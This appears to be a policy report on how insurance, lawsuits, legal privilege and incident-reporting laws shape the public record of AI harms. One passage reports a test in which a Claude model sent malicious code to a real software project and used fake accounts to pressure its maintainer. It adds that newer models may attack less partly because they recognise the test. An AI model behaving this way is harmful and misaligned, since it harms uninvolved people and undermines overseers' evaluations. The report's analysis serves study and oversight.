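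California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the authorities. Members of the public can report incidents too. The law exempts individual reports from public-records requests, so researchers will see only anonymous annual summaries, which start in 2027. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report.

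SB 53 and the RAISE Act target disasters and dangerous behaviour by advanced models. Neither state's reports would include the clinic patient with the blood clot, whose case would be recorded only if it led to a claim, a news story or a complaint. Mandatory reporting therefore avoids the bias that insurance could introduce, but in these two states it covers only a small group of companies and a few kinds of harm.

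### Lawsuits and incidents differ in kind

*Visible to the Court* (2026) compares opinions from US federal courts with entries in the AI Incident Database. The shares differ widely.

| Subject | Share of court opinions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 28.79% | 0.20% (closest category) |
| Discrimination and unequal performance | 4.69% | 14.88% |
| Safety failures and limitations of AI systems | No clear counterpart | 26.42% |
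| Disinformation and surveillance | No clear counterpart | 8.50% |

The categories don't match exactly, and federal opinions leave out state courts and most cases that settle early. But the gap in intellectual property is far too large for differences in labelling to explain. Authors and publishers with valuable copyrights do sue wealthy companies, but their suits have hardly affected the incident list, whose editors look for systems that cause harm in use. This is the best available evidence that AI litigation can surge without a surge in recorded AI failures.

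Discrimination by AI tools is more likely to appear in published reports than in lawsuits. An applicant whom a hiring tool rejects may never learn that software made the decision or how it treated other people, so she has little basis for a lawsuit. A journalist or researcher who tests the tool on many applicants can find the pattern and publish it.

In *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, an article for the insurance trade, Sellers (2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Companies that use AI systems made by others rarely appear in the data. They may cause little harm, or the people they harm may not know that AI was involved, as with the clinic's scheduling tool.

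Many cases on one list may have no match on the other, as with malpractice claims and injuries in New York. The 35% obtained by dividing 249 by 713 is therefore not the share of AI incidents that lead to a lawsuit.

Insurers have few AI claims of their own to learn from, so they have reason to care about incident data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that they combine records of harm, near-misses and litigation, but notes that the public record of litigation is incomplete. Armilla, which insures AI risks, says it tests AI systems and also monitors litigation trends, regulation and contracts.

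Litigation trends alone could easily exaggerate the danger of AI. *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports that American lawsuits over generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025. The figure comes from a report that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re produced with MIT and Testudo, a company in the AI insurance business. The increase is measured from 2021, when ChatGPT didn't exist and few people used generative AI. Insurers need to know that legal costs are growing, but the increase in lawsuits doesn't show that the systems fail more often per use.

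### An incident without a claimant

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and its safeguards against hacking switched off. The model sent malicious code to a software project that real people maintain and set up fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), nobody was harmed.

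The incident had no victim, so there was no claim, and insurance could not have changed that. If the code had done damage, the maintainer would probably have blamed human hackers, since the accounts were designed to look like people's. The new laws might not have covered the incident either. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. California's law covers deception without injury only when a model deceives its own developer to evade control, and not during a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The public knows what happened because the institute and Anthropic each published an account three months later.

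The institute could also run the same scenario again, which nobody can do with a lawsuit. Telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested, so the lower rate may partly reflect their recognising the test.

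## How insurance can keep incidents out of the record

Insurance can increase the number of claims and still reduce the number that become public. For example, if insurance doubles the number of claims but the share that becomes public falls by more than half, fewer claims enter the public record.

Nobody seems to have compared that share for insured and uninsured defendants. Researchers have studied how insurers, lawyers and policyholders handle information after something goes wrong, mostly in cybersecurity and medicine.

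### Telling the insurer and nobody else

Standard American business liability policies require the policyholder to tell the insurer about an accident only when it "may result in a claim" (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, 2023). If a nurse notices that the clinic's tool has ranked a swollen calf among the muscle strains, and calls the patient in the same day, the clinic has nothing to report. Researchers could learn a lot from near misses about how often the tool fails, but the insurer's files usually don't include them.

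Policies also commonly forbid the policyholder to admit fault or promise payment without the insurer's consent. The insurer has good reason for this rule, since a careless apology could cost it $300,000. But the rule may also keep a clinic from writing to its patients to explain what the tool did. Patients are then less likely to learn that software ranked their messages, so the rule may reduce claims as well as publicity.

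Premiums often rise after a claim, which gives policyholders a reason to pay for small losses themselves. If a $4,000 claim would add $1,500 to a clinic's premium in each of the next three years, the clinic saves $500 by paying the patient directly. The risk is that the injury turns out to be worse and the insurer refuses to pay because the clinic gave no notice. Paying quietly makes most sense when the size of the loss is clear from the start, as with a wrong price or refund. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* includes in its list of AI failures Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy that the airline then had to honour. The mistake became public because the passenger took the airline to a tribunal. If the airline had paid at once, the mistake would probably not be in any database.

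When a larger claim settles, the insurer may want secrecy more than a single clinic would. If it covers 200 clinics that use the same tool, news of one payment could prompt claims against the other 199. Confidential settlements mainly hide claims that settle before anyone sues. If the patient has already sued, the complaint normally stays in the court's files, and the settlement mainly hides the evidence. Some of the hidden claims will be groundless, so secrecy keeps false reports of harm out of the record as well as true ones.

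The insurer has a file on every claim, and a large insurer might know more about the harm AI tools do than any researcher. But it has a reason to keep those files private, because competitors could use them to set their own prices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that insurers have historically kept such data to themselves when a type of insurance is new. American antitrust law allows them to pool claims data, so the main obstacle is competition. Insurers have sold standalone cyber policies since about 2000 (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, *Lessons Lost*, 2023), but the major ones didn't form CyberAcuView, a company for sharing their data, until 2021.

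### Why investigators stop writing things down

In cyber insurance, information about an attack often doesn't reach even the insurer's files. Cyber policies cover a company's own costs after an attack on its computers, as well as claims from people whose data the attackers stole. The company usually needs specialists to find out how the attackers got in. Their findings could help other companies protect themselves, but could also help anyone who wants to sue the company.

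American courts let plaintiffs demand an opponent's documents through a process called discovery, but two protections limit it. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, including those with a consultant who helps the lawyer give it. Work-product immunity covers material that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither protection lets a company hide a fact such as its failure to update a server, but plaintiffs may never learn that fact without the investigators' report. Lawyers therefore often hire and direct the investigators, hoping that courts will treat the report as part of the legal advice.

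Schwarcz and his co-authors interviewed 69 people between 2020 and 2022. *Lessons Lost*, which draws on the same interviews, lists 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people from the insurance industry and five others. Of the 23 lawyers asked in detail about their practices, none always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because a report would have to "document all the screw ups".

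After federal courts ordered Capital One, a bank, and Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, to give plaintiffs their investigators' reports in 2020 and 2021, lawyers responded by having fewer reports written. One lawyer said that about 75% of cases had produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at least 75% now did not. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) repeats the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to assume that privilege will not protect communications with investigators.

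The existing reports are a biased sample. Lawyers were more willing to ask for a report when a company had strong security and the attackers got in anyway. They were less willing when the investigators had found gross failures or when a lawsuit was likely. Someone who read only these reports might conclude that attackers mostly succeed against careful companies. Lawyers also influence the wording. A former investigator described arguing for two or three days with lawyers who objected to calling a particular server vulnerable.

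Insurers almost never receive written findings. Lawyers usually brief them by phone, and some show slides but won't let the insurer keep or photograph them. The lawyers mainly worry that sharing a document would waive its legal protection, though some also fear that the insurer would use it to deny cover or raise the premium. One of the largest American cyber insurers sees an investigator's report in less than 5% of its claims. Most insurers accept this because they would have to pay if the report helped a plaintiff win, and because they might lose customers by insisting on seeing it. The staff who set prices were more interested in the reports than the staff who handled claims.

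### What the interviews can support

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They recruited interviewees through leading firms, advertisements and recommendations, and didn't track how many people refused. Almost all of their evidence concerns the United States. But they spoke to people at 70% of the law firms that worked with more than two major cyber insurers, and they asked interviewees to correct a summary of the findings. Their description of what lawyers do is credible, but the percentages are rough.

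The figure of "about half" may understate how many attacks produce no report, because the lawyers most likely to forbid reports worked at firms that handle large numbers of attacks for insurers. Suppose one firm handles 1,000 attacks a year and asks for a report on 5% of them, while another handles 20 and asks for a report on 75%. Half the firms usually ask for a report, but only 65 of the 1,020 attacks, or 6%, produce one.

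The evidence that insurance causes this is weaker. Lawyers who worked independently of insurers gave similar advice and cited the same rulings, so fear of lawsuits may be enough to explain the advice. Insurance does bring lawyers in early, since the emergency number on a cyber policy often connects the caller to a law firm. It also concentrates the work among a few firms, with four holding 38% of the places on insurers' lists of approved law firms. But without insurance, a small company might be unable to afford investigators, and so would have no findings to write down.

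The interviews also provide more evidence about the causes of attacks than about their number. American states require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked, so many attacks become public even if nobody records how they happened. But if nobody records that AI caused a harm, the harm may not be counted as an AI incident at all. If the file on the clinic's patient lists only "delayed appointment", nobody will count her blood clot as an AI failure.

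Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect insurers to have trouble with AI similar to the trouble they have with cyber insurance. Cyber insurers often can't tell from their own claims data which safeguards a company had in place, partly because the lawyers insurers supply don't want anyone to record it. Crashes of driverless cars should be easier to study because they are hard to hide. For less visible failures, Schwarcz and Wolff would rather rely on laws that require companies to report, such as California's SB 53, than on insurers.

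### Doctors missing from the Data Bank

In medicine, the way a case settles can determine whether a payment appears under a doctor's name. The National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) is a federal database of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions that hospitals and licensing boards use to check a doctor's history. The law, reproduced in LSU's *National Practitioner Data Bank*, requires anyone who pays a malpractice claim for a doctor's benefit to report it, whether the money comes from an insurer or a hospital's own funds. There is no minimum amount, according to NPDB training material. Under the same law, readers are not to presume from a settlement that malpractice occurred.

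However, a payment made solely for the benefit of a hospital or clinic does not go into the register, as the NPDB's *Q&A* explains. Suppose a patient sues a surgeon and the hospital that employs her. If the patient's lawyer drops the surgeon from the suit and the hospital pays $400,000, the register has no entry for the surgeon. Critics call this the "corporate shield". The campaign group Public Citizen wrote in *'Corporate Shield' Loophole Violates Federal Law and Jeopardizes Patient Safety* (2014) that hospitals' lawyers often ask for the dismissal during settlement talks.

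Dismissing a doctor from a lawsuit before a settlement to avoid a report breaks the rules if the dismissal is a condition of the settlement. Under NPDB guidance (2025), the payment then counts as made for the doctor, and the payer must report it. But a patient may also drop a surgeon because the evidence against her is weak, in which case she should have no entry. The two cases look much the same from outside. In Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital malpractice defense tactic unfair, critics say*, the NPDB's director acknowledged that dismissing doctors before a settlement was a way to avoid a report.

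Nobody knows how often this happens. The Alliance for Patient Safety quotes a 2003 report from the US health department, which warned that the practice could "mask the extent of substandard care" but said its extent "cannot be measured with available data". GAO's *National Practitioner Data Bank*, a 2000 report by Congress's auditors, found that the agency running the data bank had tried and failed to quantify underreporting. The auditors considered hospitals' failure to report disciplinary actions a more urgent problem. The agency proposed a rule to close the gap in 1998 and withdrew it in 2009. Public Citizen petitioned for a new rule in 2014 and sued two years later because it had received no answer.

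Public Citizen thinks the shield is probably one reason reported payments had fallen over the previous decade, since hospitals were employing more doctors. If there are 1,000 payments a year over doctors' mistakes and the share that hospitals absorb grows from 20% to 35%, the number of entries falls from 800 to 650, or by 19%, even if doctors make as many mistakes as before. Similarly, if a patient drops the software company from her suit before the clinic's insurer settles, the AI tool may not appear in the record of the payment.

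A hospital can use the same tactic without insurance by paying from its own funds. Public Citizen's *HHS Has Failed to Report Nearly Two-Thirds of Its Medical Malpractice Payments* describes a case with no private insurer, in which for more than two decades the health department did not report most of the malpractice payments involving its own staff.

### Insurers as collectors of evidence

Insurers' files can become good public data if a regulator demands them. Texas required insurers to report paid claims, and when it discovered that some weren't filing all their reports, it began checking the reports against each insurer's total payments. Silver and colleagues consider the Texas records more reliable than the Data Bank, which nobody audits for accuracy or completeness. Self-insured hospitals did not file these reports, so payments by commercial insurers were more likely to be recorded.

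Insurers have also shared claims voluntarily. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a project in which malpractice insurers opened confidential files on anesthesia claims to the American Society of Anesthesiologists, which used them to develop safer practices. Doctors who adopted them paid 15–25% lower premiums. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the paper cites sources that attribute much of the decline to the project and similar efforts. The claims helped identify causes, but they could not have shown the death rate because they cover only patients or families who sought compensation.

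For AI, the paper focuses on agents, which carry out tasks with little human oversight, and proposes that insurers require policyholders to keep evidence from the start. A company would log the software version, the agent's inputs and outputs, the outside tools it used and any near misses. Auditors would check the company's safeguards every year, and testers would probe the system more often, perhaps quarterly. After a major loss, the insurer could demand a structured report before settling the claim. Investigators would have to establish whether the cause was, for example, corrupted training data, a malicious prompt or bad instructions from the company, because each needs a different remedy. Reporting only that a chatbot had "hallucinated", or made something up, would not be enough.

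Insurers have a financial reason to want these logs. An insurer that excludes faults in the underlying model can't enforce the exclusion unless it can show that an error began there. Logs would also capture failures that no victim noticed, since agents often keep running normally while producing plausible but wrong results. The clinic's logs would record every swollen calf that the tool had ranked as a muscle strain, including those of patients who turned out not to have a clot.

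Lawyers would also find it harder to keep logs confidential than an investigator's report, because courts rarely protect records that a company makes in the ordinary course of business. After a breach in 2015, Premera Blue Cross, a health insurer, tried to withhold security audits from the previous two years, and the court did not allow it because the audits were a normal business function. So an insurer that requires logs from the first day of a policy will probably preserve more evidence than one that asks for a report after the harm, and a company's lawyers may resist the requirement for that reason. Some lawyers interviewed by Schwarcz and colleagues toned down security assessments, and one told the testers to leave a terrible assessment in draft. An automatic log is harder to tone down, although a lawyer could advise the company not to keep it for long.

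It's less clear that insurers would insist on seeing investigators' reports. Schwarcz and colleagues heard of a foreign cyber insurer that refused to pay until it saw the report, and it got the report. Another insurer had drafted a policy that required customers to hand over all such reports, but wasn't yet pushing it. A third questioned customers after paying their claims, when the customers no longer risked losing the payout, and often still learned little. The payment card industry has had more success getting findings. Its contracts require companies that lose card data to let an approved investigator examine the breach and share the findings with the industry's council. Few businesses can afford to stop taking cards, whereas a customer who dislikes an insurer's terms can look for another insurer.

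*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers pool the data they collect in a shared database. It argues that insurers have less reason to hoard AI data than cyber data, because AI data goes out of date within months and much of it, such as how often a model makes things up, would not help attackers. The lead author works for an AI insurance firm and many of the other contributors work for insurers, so they have an interest in presenting the industry as part of the solution. But the paper acknowledges that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging findings, and that developers are unlikely to volunteer near misses that could hurt their reputations. It therefore asks governments to make companies disclose severe incidents and to change the court rules that reward companies for hiding evidence. Most near misses would not count as severe, so they would probably stay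 in the files of the company and its insurer.

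## The feedback loop and the AI insurance market

Claims that become known can change how many people claim afterwards. An insurer that receives more AI claims may raise its premiums or stop covering AI. Legislators may change the rules on fault. After news of a large settlement, other injured people may call a lawyer and other companies may buy insurance. If insurance raises the claiming rate, those new policies lead to more claims, which bring more news.

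Nobody seems to have measured this loop for AI, but a simple model with invented numbers shows how it could distort a record.

### How claims could lead to more claims

Suppose AI systems cause H harms a year. When there are no claims on record, a share p of those harms leads to a claim. Each claim that enters the record then adds a small amount, k, to the next year's claiming rate. If every claim enters the record,

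**next year's claims = H × (p + k × this year's claims)**

The number stops changing when next year's claims equal this year's. Calling that number C gives C = H(p + kC), which rearranges to

**C = Hp / (1 − Hk)**

The formula works only while Hk is below 1.

Insurance could account for both p and k. Suppose victims file claims for 6% of the harms that insured companies cause and 1% of the harms that uninsured companies cause. If insured companies initially cause 20% of all harms, p is 2%. Suppose also that each recorded claim leads more companies to buy insurance, raising the insured companies' share of harms by one percentage point the following year. Because the two claim rates differ by five percentage points, each claim raises the overall rate by 0.05 percentage points, so k is 0.0005.

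With 1,000 harms a year, 20 people claim in the first year. Insured companies then cause 40% of the harms, which brings 30 claims in the second year and 35 in the third. The number eventually settles at 40, twice the first year's total, although the AI systems cause as much harm as before.

Each claim produces Hk extra claims the next year, in this case half a claim. Hk resembles the reproduction number of an infectious disease. If Hk is below 1, claims level off, and if it is 1 or more, they keep growing until something outside the formula stops them.

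| What changes | Harms | Share caused by insured companies | Claiming rate | Claims after settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 60% | 4% | 40 |
| AI systems cause half as much harm | 500 | 33% | 2.7% | 13 |
| AI systems cause a fifth more harm | 1,200 | 80% | 5% | 60 |
| Lawyers' advertising adds one point to both claiming rates | 1,000 | 80% | 6% | 60 |

The feedback loop magnifies changes in harm in both directions. When harm halves, claims fall to a third of their previous level, because fewer claims lead fewer companies to buy insurance, which makes the remaining victims less likely to claim. When harm rises by a fifth, claims rise by half.

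It can also produce false ones. The advertising campaign in the last row raises the number of claims as much as a 20% rise in harm would. A single burst of 20 mistaken claims would lead to another 20 over the following years, whether or not any of the original 20 succeeded.

### Where the model breaks down

The model relies on five assumptions, none of them quite true: insurance doesn't affect how much harm AI systems cause, every claim enters the record, every claim has the same effect, companies drop insurance as readily as they buy it, and insurers will sell to anyone who asks.

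Claims can't grow without limit, because insured companies can't cause more than 100% of the harms. In this example the claiming rate can't exceed 6%, so 1,500 harms can produce at most 90 claims, although the formula gives 120. Confidential settlements weaken the feedback loop. If only half the claims become known, k is effectively halved and the number of claims levels off at about 27 instead of 40.

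Companies may also be slow to drop insurance. Boyer found that Canadian companies bought directors' liability insurance mostly because they had bought it the year before. If companies that bought AI cover after a scare kept it, halving the harm would cut claims from 40 to 20, not 13. The loop would then magnify increases more than decreases.

The assumption that insurers will always sell matters most. If each recorded claim instead led insurers to withdraw enough cover to lower the insured share by one point, k would be −0.0005, and 1,000 harms would produce about 13 claims while 500 would produce about 8. Halving harm would then cut claims by only about 40%. So the loop could exaggerate or understate real changes in harm, depending on whether claims lead to more insurance or less.

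### Insurers write AI out of their policies

For most of the time that businesses have used generative AI, ordinary insurance policies covered it without mentioning it, which lawyers call "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that insurers absorbed AI-related losses because nothing in those policies excluded them.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers and is owned by the data company Verisk, introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which most businesses carry. According to Verisk's descriptions in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, when they arise out of generative AI. A narrower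 version removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third removes cover for bodily injury and property damage arising from a company's products or finished work.

ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can "create content or responses". Even a slight link between the AI and the harm may be enough for an insurer to refuse a claim. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a building contractor who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer may be able to refuse the whole claim.

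The software company in the clinic example could lose its cover this way. If its tool uses a language model to write the message offering an appointment, the tool creates responses, and the patient's clot is a bodily injury. Software that only gave each message an urgency score might fall outside the definition, although it would have delayed her appointment just as long. Her lawyer could therefore find the company insured or uninsured because of a design choice unrelated to the harm.

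Some insurers have gone further than ISO. W.R. Berkley filed wording that excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI systems, sponsored the research. *The AI Coverage Gap*, from the American law firm Lathrop GPM, describes "absolute" AI exclusions in policies that cover directors, employment disputes and the management of pension funds.

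As CSIS points out, under Berkley's wording a defendant could lose its insurance coverage just because the plaintiff's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint. A lawyer who wants to be paid would have a strong reason to leave AI out and accuse the company of ordinary carelessness. Berkley could still refuse to pay if it found out that AI was involved, so this wouldn't always work. When it did, the claim would go ahead, but researchers searching court records for AI failures wouldn't find it. Recorded AI incidents could therefore fall even if the number of claims stayed the same.

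### How many policies have changed

Most of the evidence comes from filings, in which insurers submit new wording to state regulators. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, found no generative AI exclusions in mid-2025 and 4,078 filing records by July 31, 2026. Of these records, 2,369 were in force, and nearly all 4,078 concerned types of insurance that small businesses commonly buy. CSIS says more than 60 insurance groups have filed, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG.

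These figures don't show how many businesses have lost cover. An insurer that files the same form in 40 states would appear in the count 40 times. Rosanes (2026) is headlined *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, but the figure in the article is the same 2,369 filing records. An insurer can also file a form and never use it. AIG told regulators that claims from generative AI would "likely increase over time", but it has said it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the Big “I”, an association of independent insurance agents, calls such forms a "back-pocket tool".

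Regulators have rarely objected, but reports seem to disagree on how many requests they have approved. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a finding by the news site The Information that states had approved more than 80% of requests. Big “I” cites an analysis of filings up to April 21, 2026, in which just over 41% were approved and fewer than 1% refused. Many of the rest may still have been pending.

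The same analysis found that about 40% of the AI exclusions insurers filed were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a company's main policy has run out. Excluding AI from these policies lowers the total available for a very large claim but does not affect a $300,000 one. The effect on everyday claims depends on whether the exclusions spread to main policies.

CSIS also reproduces a chart by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of business insurance. The chart marks 90 of the 112 combinations (80%) as excluded. This percentage overstates the gap in cover, because a company needs only one policy to cover a given risk, and some policies aren't meant to cover certain risks. Cyber insurance, for example, isn't expected to pay for physical injuries. At least one type of policy covered each of injuries, privacy breaches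 and discrimination by hiring tools when the association published the chart in October 2025, before ISO's exclusions took effect.

### Specialist cover and its limits

The market for policies that explicitly cover AI is small but growing. Munich Re has offered one since 2018 that pays when an AI system performs worse than an agreed target. Armilla, which started selling in 2025, covers up to $25 million per customer in losses from inaccurate or underperforming AI. In January 2026, Testudo started selling policies that cover lawsuits over generative AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, offers up to $50 million in cover to companies whose AI agents pass its tests. In June 2026, the insurer CFC added AI cover to seven of its products.

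Some established insurers cover part of the risk. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge* reports that QBE will pay fines under the EU AI Act up to 2.5% of the policy limit, or $250,000 on a $10 million policy. Chubb covers some AI incidents but not those that could affect many customers at once. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some insurers in Britain have begun to state that they cover AI, while American insurers still focus on exclusions.

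These products may not help the businesses most likely to lose silent cover. AXA XL's AI cover, for example, applies to companies that develop or run their own generative models, not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. Rosanes found no replacement cover from "admitted" insurers, the state-licensed companies that supply most small businesses. In Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally says that most companies haven't bought AI policies. Her company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so she has a commercial interest in this gap, but the limited range of products makes her claim plausible.

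CSIS quotes a survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's insurance market whose answers rested mostly on "views and opinions rather than data". Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, said in February 2026 that general liability insurers did not model or price AI risks at all. If so, incident data has had little effect on premiums so far. The growth in lawsuits seems to have had more effect on whether insurers offer cover than on how much they charge for it.

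Publicity about losses could make insurers reluctant to sell cover, but it can also increase demand for it. Standalone cyber insurance grew to billions of dollars in annual premiums after hackers broke into large companies such as Target and Equifax between 2013 and 2017. For AI, CSIS cites a Geneva Association survey in which more than 90% of corporate insurance buyers wanted cover for generative AI and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more for it.

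### The leading laboratories

OpenAI has secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times, though Semafor notes that sources disagreed about the amount. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI was also considering self-insurance, using some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors.

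Another option is a captive, a subsidiary that a company sets up and funds to insure itself. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their online risks. CSIS describes a captive as a way to divide up a company's own balance sheet, since it adds no outside money unless it buys reinsurance. A captive also keeps claims records inside the company, so other insurers learn nothing from them.

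*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit, and that its insurance did not cover the full amount. In the October 2026 prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warns that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to pay. It adds that its current policies may not provide "sufficient coverage" for the "scale of harm", as quoted by Zeballos-Roig in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Companies have to disclose risks to investors in a prospectus and tend to list everything they can think of, so the warning is better evidence about the size of the insurance market than about the chance of a catastrophe.

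The laboratories also limit what they owe business customers. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the scheduling company paid $6,000 for a year's use of a model and then owed the patient $300,000, it could recover at most $6,000 under such a contract. The cap doesn't bind the patient, who never signed the contract and could try suing the laboratory directly. Laboratories agree to cover customers against copyright and similar claims, but not against claims of injury, discrimination or defamation.

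### Proposals for compulsory cover

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has called on governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as operators of nuclear power stations must. He expects insurers to investigate the companies before covering them, which would push the companies to invest in safety.

American nuclear insurance has three layers under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each operator carries private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, and the government stands behind both. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from CSIS, describes a sketch of an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions.

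CSIS objects that the comparison is limited. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites under one regulator, and an accident causes one local disaster. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses at the same time, and no agency has a list of those businesses. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a government backstop but hold it in reserve until there is better data on losses.

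In the model, a law that made every company buy insurance would raise the claiming rate to 6%, so claims would jump from 40 to 60 with no extra harm. Researchers would have to allow for that jump. After that, changes in claims would follow changes in harm more closely, because news of claims could no longer change who was insured. If harm then halved, claims would halve too, from 60 to 30.

Bengio's proposal would probably increase claims only slightly, because it concerns leading developers, most of which are rich enough to be worth suing without insurance. A mandate for small companies that build products on their models would have a much larger effect. Chinese ministries issued guidelines in March 2026 that encourage specialised AI insurance, but wider cover there might add few claims because Chinese insurers face far fewer lawsuits than American ones.

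### Lawsuits grew before AI insurance did

American lawsuits over generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to the Gallagher Re report. Dedicated AI cover hardly existed for most of that period. This could mean that litigation grows without insurers, or that the feedback loop was operating through silent cover.

The 978% figure measures growth in a running total, which can only go up. Risk & Insurance reports that the total passed 700 suits between 2020 and 2025, so it must have been about 65 in 2021. Reported growth was 59% from 2023 to 2024 and 137% from 2024 to 2025. If those rates also describe the running total, plaintiffs filed roughly 110 suits in 2024 and 400 in 2025. Annual filings would then have nearly quadrupled, but the 978% partly reflects how few suits there were at the start.

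The count also depends on which suits are included. Wolfe Research, an investment research firm, estimates that consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits against American businesses in 2025, more than Gallagher Re's total for six years. Wolfe's count presumably includes suits over AI that doesn't generate content.

Many of the suits probably didn't depend on insurance. Patent cases make up 11.9% of Gallagher Re's total, and ordinary business policies don't cover patent infringement. Copyright cases account for another 11.2%. In the largest, Anthropic paid the authors partly with its own money, much as the mass-tort lawyers Baker interviewed would have expected.

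Silent cover is a more plausible explanation for suits against smaller businesses. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the vast majority of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that never mention them. CSIS reports that the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey say existing policies are already paying some AI claims. Gallagher Re classes 10.2% of the suits as personal-injury claims, which mostly concern the misuse of personal data, and cyber policies often cover privacy breaches. A lawyer considering such a case in 2024 could reasonably have assumed that the defendant was insured.

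So the 978% growth doesn't show that litigation against small companies can grow without insurance, because most of those companies may have been insured. It also doesn't show that insurance caused the growth, since AI use was growing too.

Exclusions could provide a better test because some insurers are applying them and others are not, and states approved them at different times. Researchers could compare claims against similar small businesses whose insurers did and did not exclude AI. If claims fell only among the businesses that lost cover, insurance had probably been prompting some of them. Insurers may apply exclusions to their riskiest customers first, so a fair test would need insurers that added the wording to every policy at once.

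### When the record improves and safety doesn't

In the model, claims settle at 40 a year when insured companies cause 60% of the harms. If insurers then exclude AI from every policy, the claiming rate falls to 1%, and 1,000 harms produce only 10 claims. Claims fall because lawyers stop taking cases against companies that can't pay, but anyone who judged safety by claims would conclude that AI had become four times as safe.

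Harm might even increase, since judgment-proof companies have less reason to take care and no insurer would be asking about their safeguards. But some businesses would stop using AI because they couldn't insure it, which would reduce the number of harms without making each use safer.

Insurers could misread the improvement too. A few years of low claims might persuade them to cover AI again at modest premiums, and the claims would then return. This cycle would start with low claims, whereas in Priest's spiral rising claims drove insurers and customers out of the market, but it too could end with insurers withdrawing after unexpected losses.

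Recorded failures would fall less than in the model if lawyers sued the laboratories instead. The exclusions will also create new lawsuits. Lyons expects businesses and insurers to dispute what "arising out of" generative AI means. Such a case would mention AI in its first paragraph and be counted as an AI lawsuit, even if the underlying accident was an ordinary one that involved an AI-written estimate.

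These effects would take time to appear. General liability policies are usually occurrence policies, so a 2025 policy that never mentions AI may still pay in 2029 for an injury that happened in 2025. If the 2026 exclusions discourage claims, the number of claims may not drop until several generations of models later, and people could easily credit the newer models for the drop.

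## Measuring AI failure rates when claiming changes

Claims data can show whether harm is rising or falling even if almost all harms go unclaimed, as long as the share that leads to claims stays the same. Suppose AI scheduling tools injure 10,000 patients one year and 8,000 the next, and 2% of those injured each year file claims. Claims fall from 200 to 160, the same 20% drop as in injuries.

Now suppose that more clinics and software companies buy insurance, and the share of injured patients who claim rises from 2% in the first year to 30% in the second. The record for the second year then holds 2,400 claims. It is much more complete, but anyone who compares the number of claims in the two years will conclude that harm has risen twelvefold. If the claiming rate stays at 30%, changes in the number of claims will again reflect changes in harm from the second year onward.

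The size of the error follows from one line, in which each change is a multiple of the earlier year:

**change in claims = change in harms × change in claiming rate**

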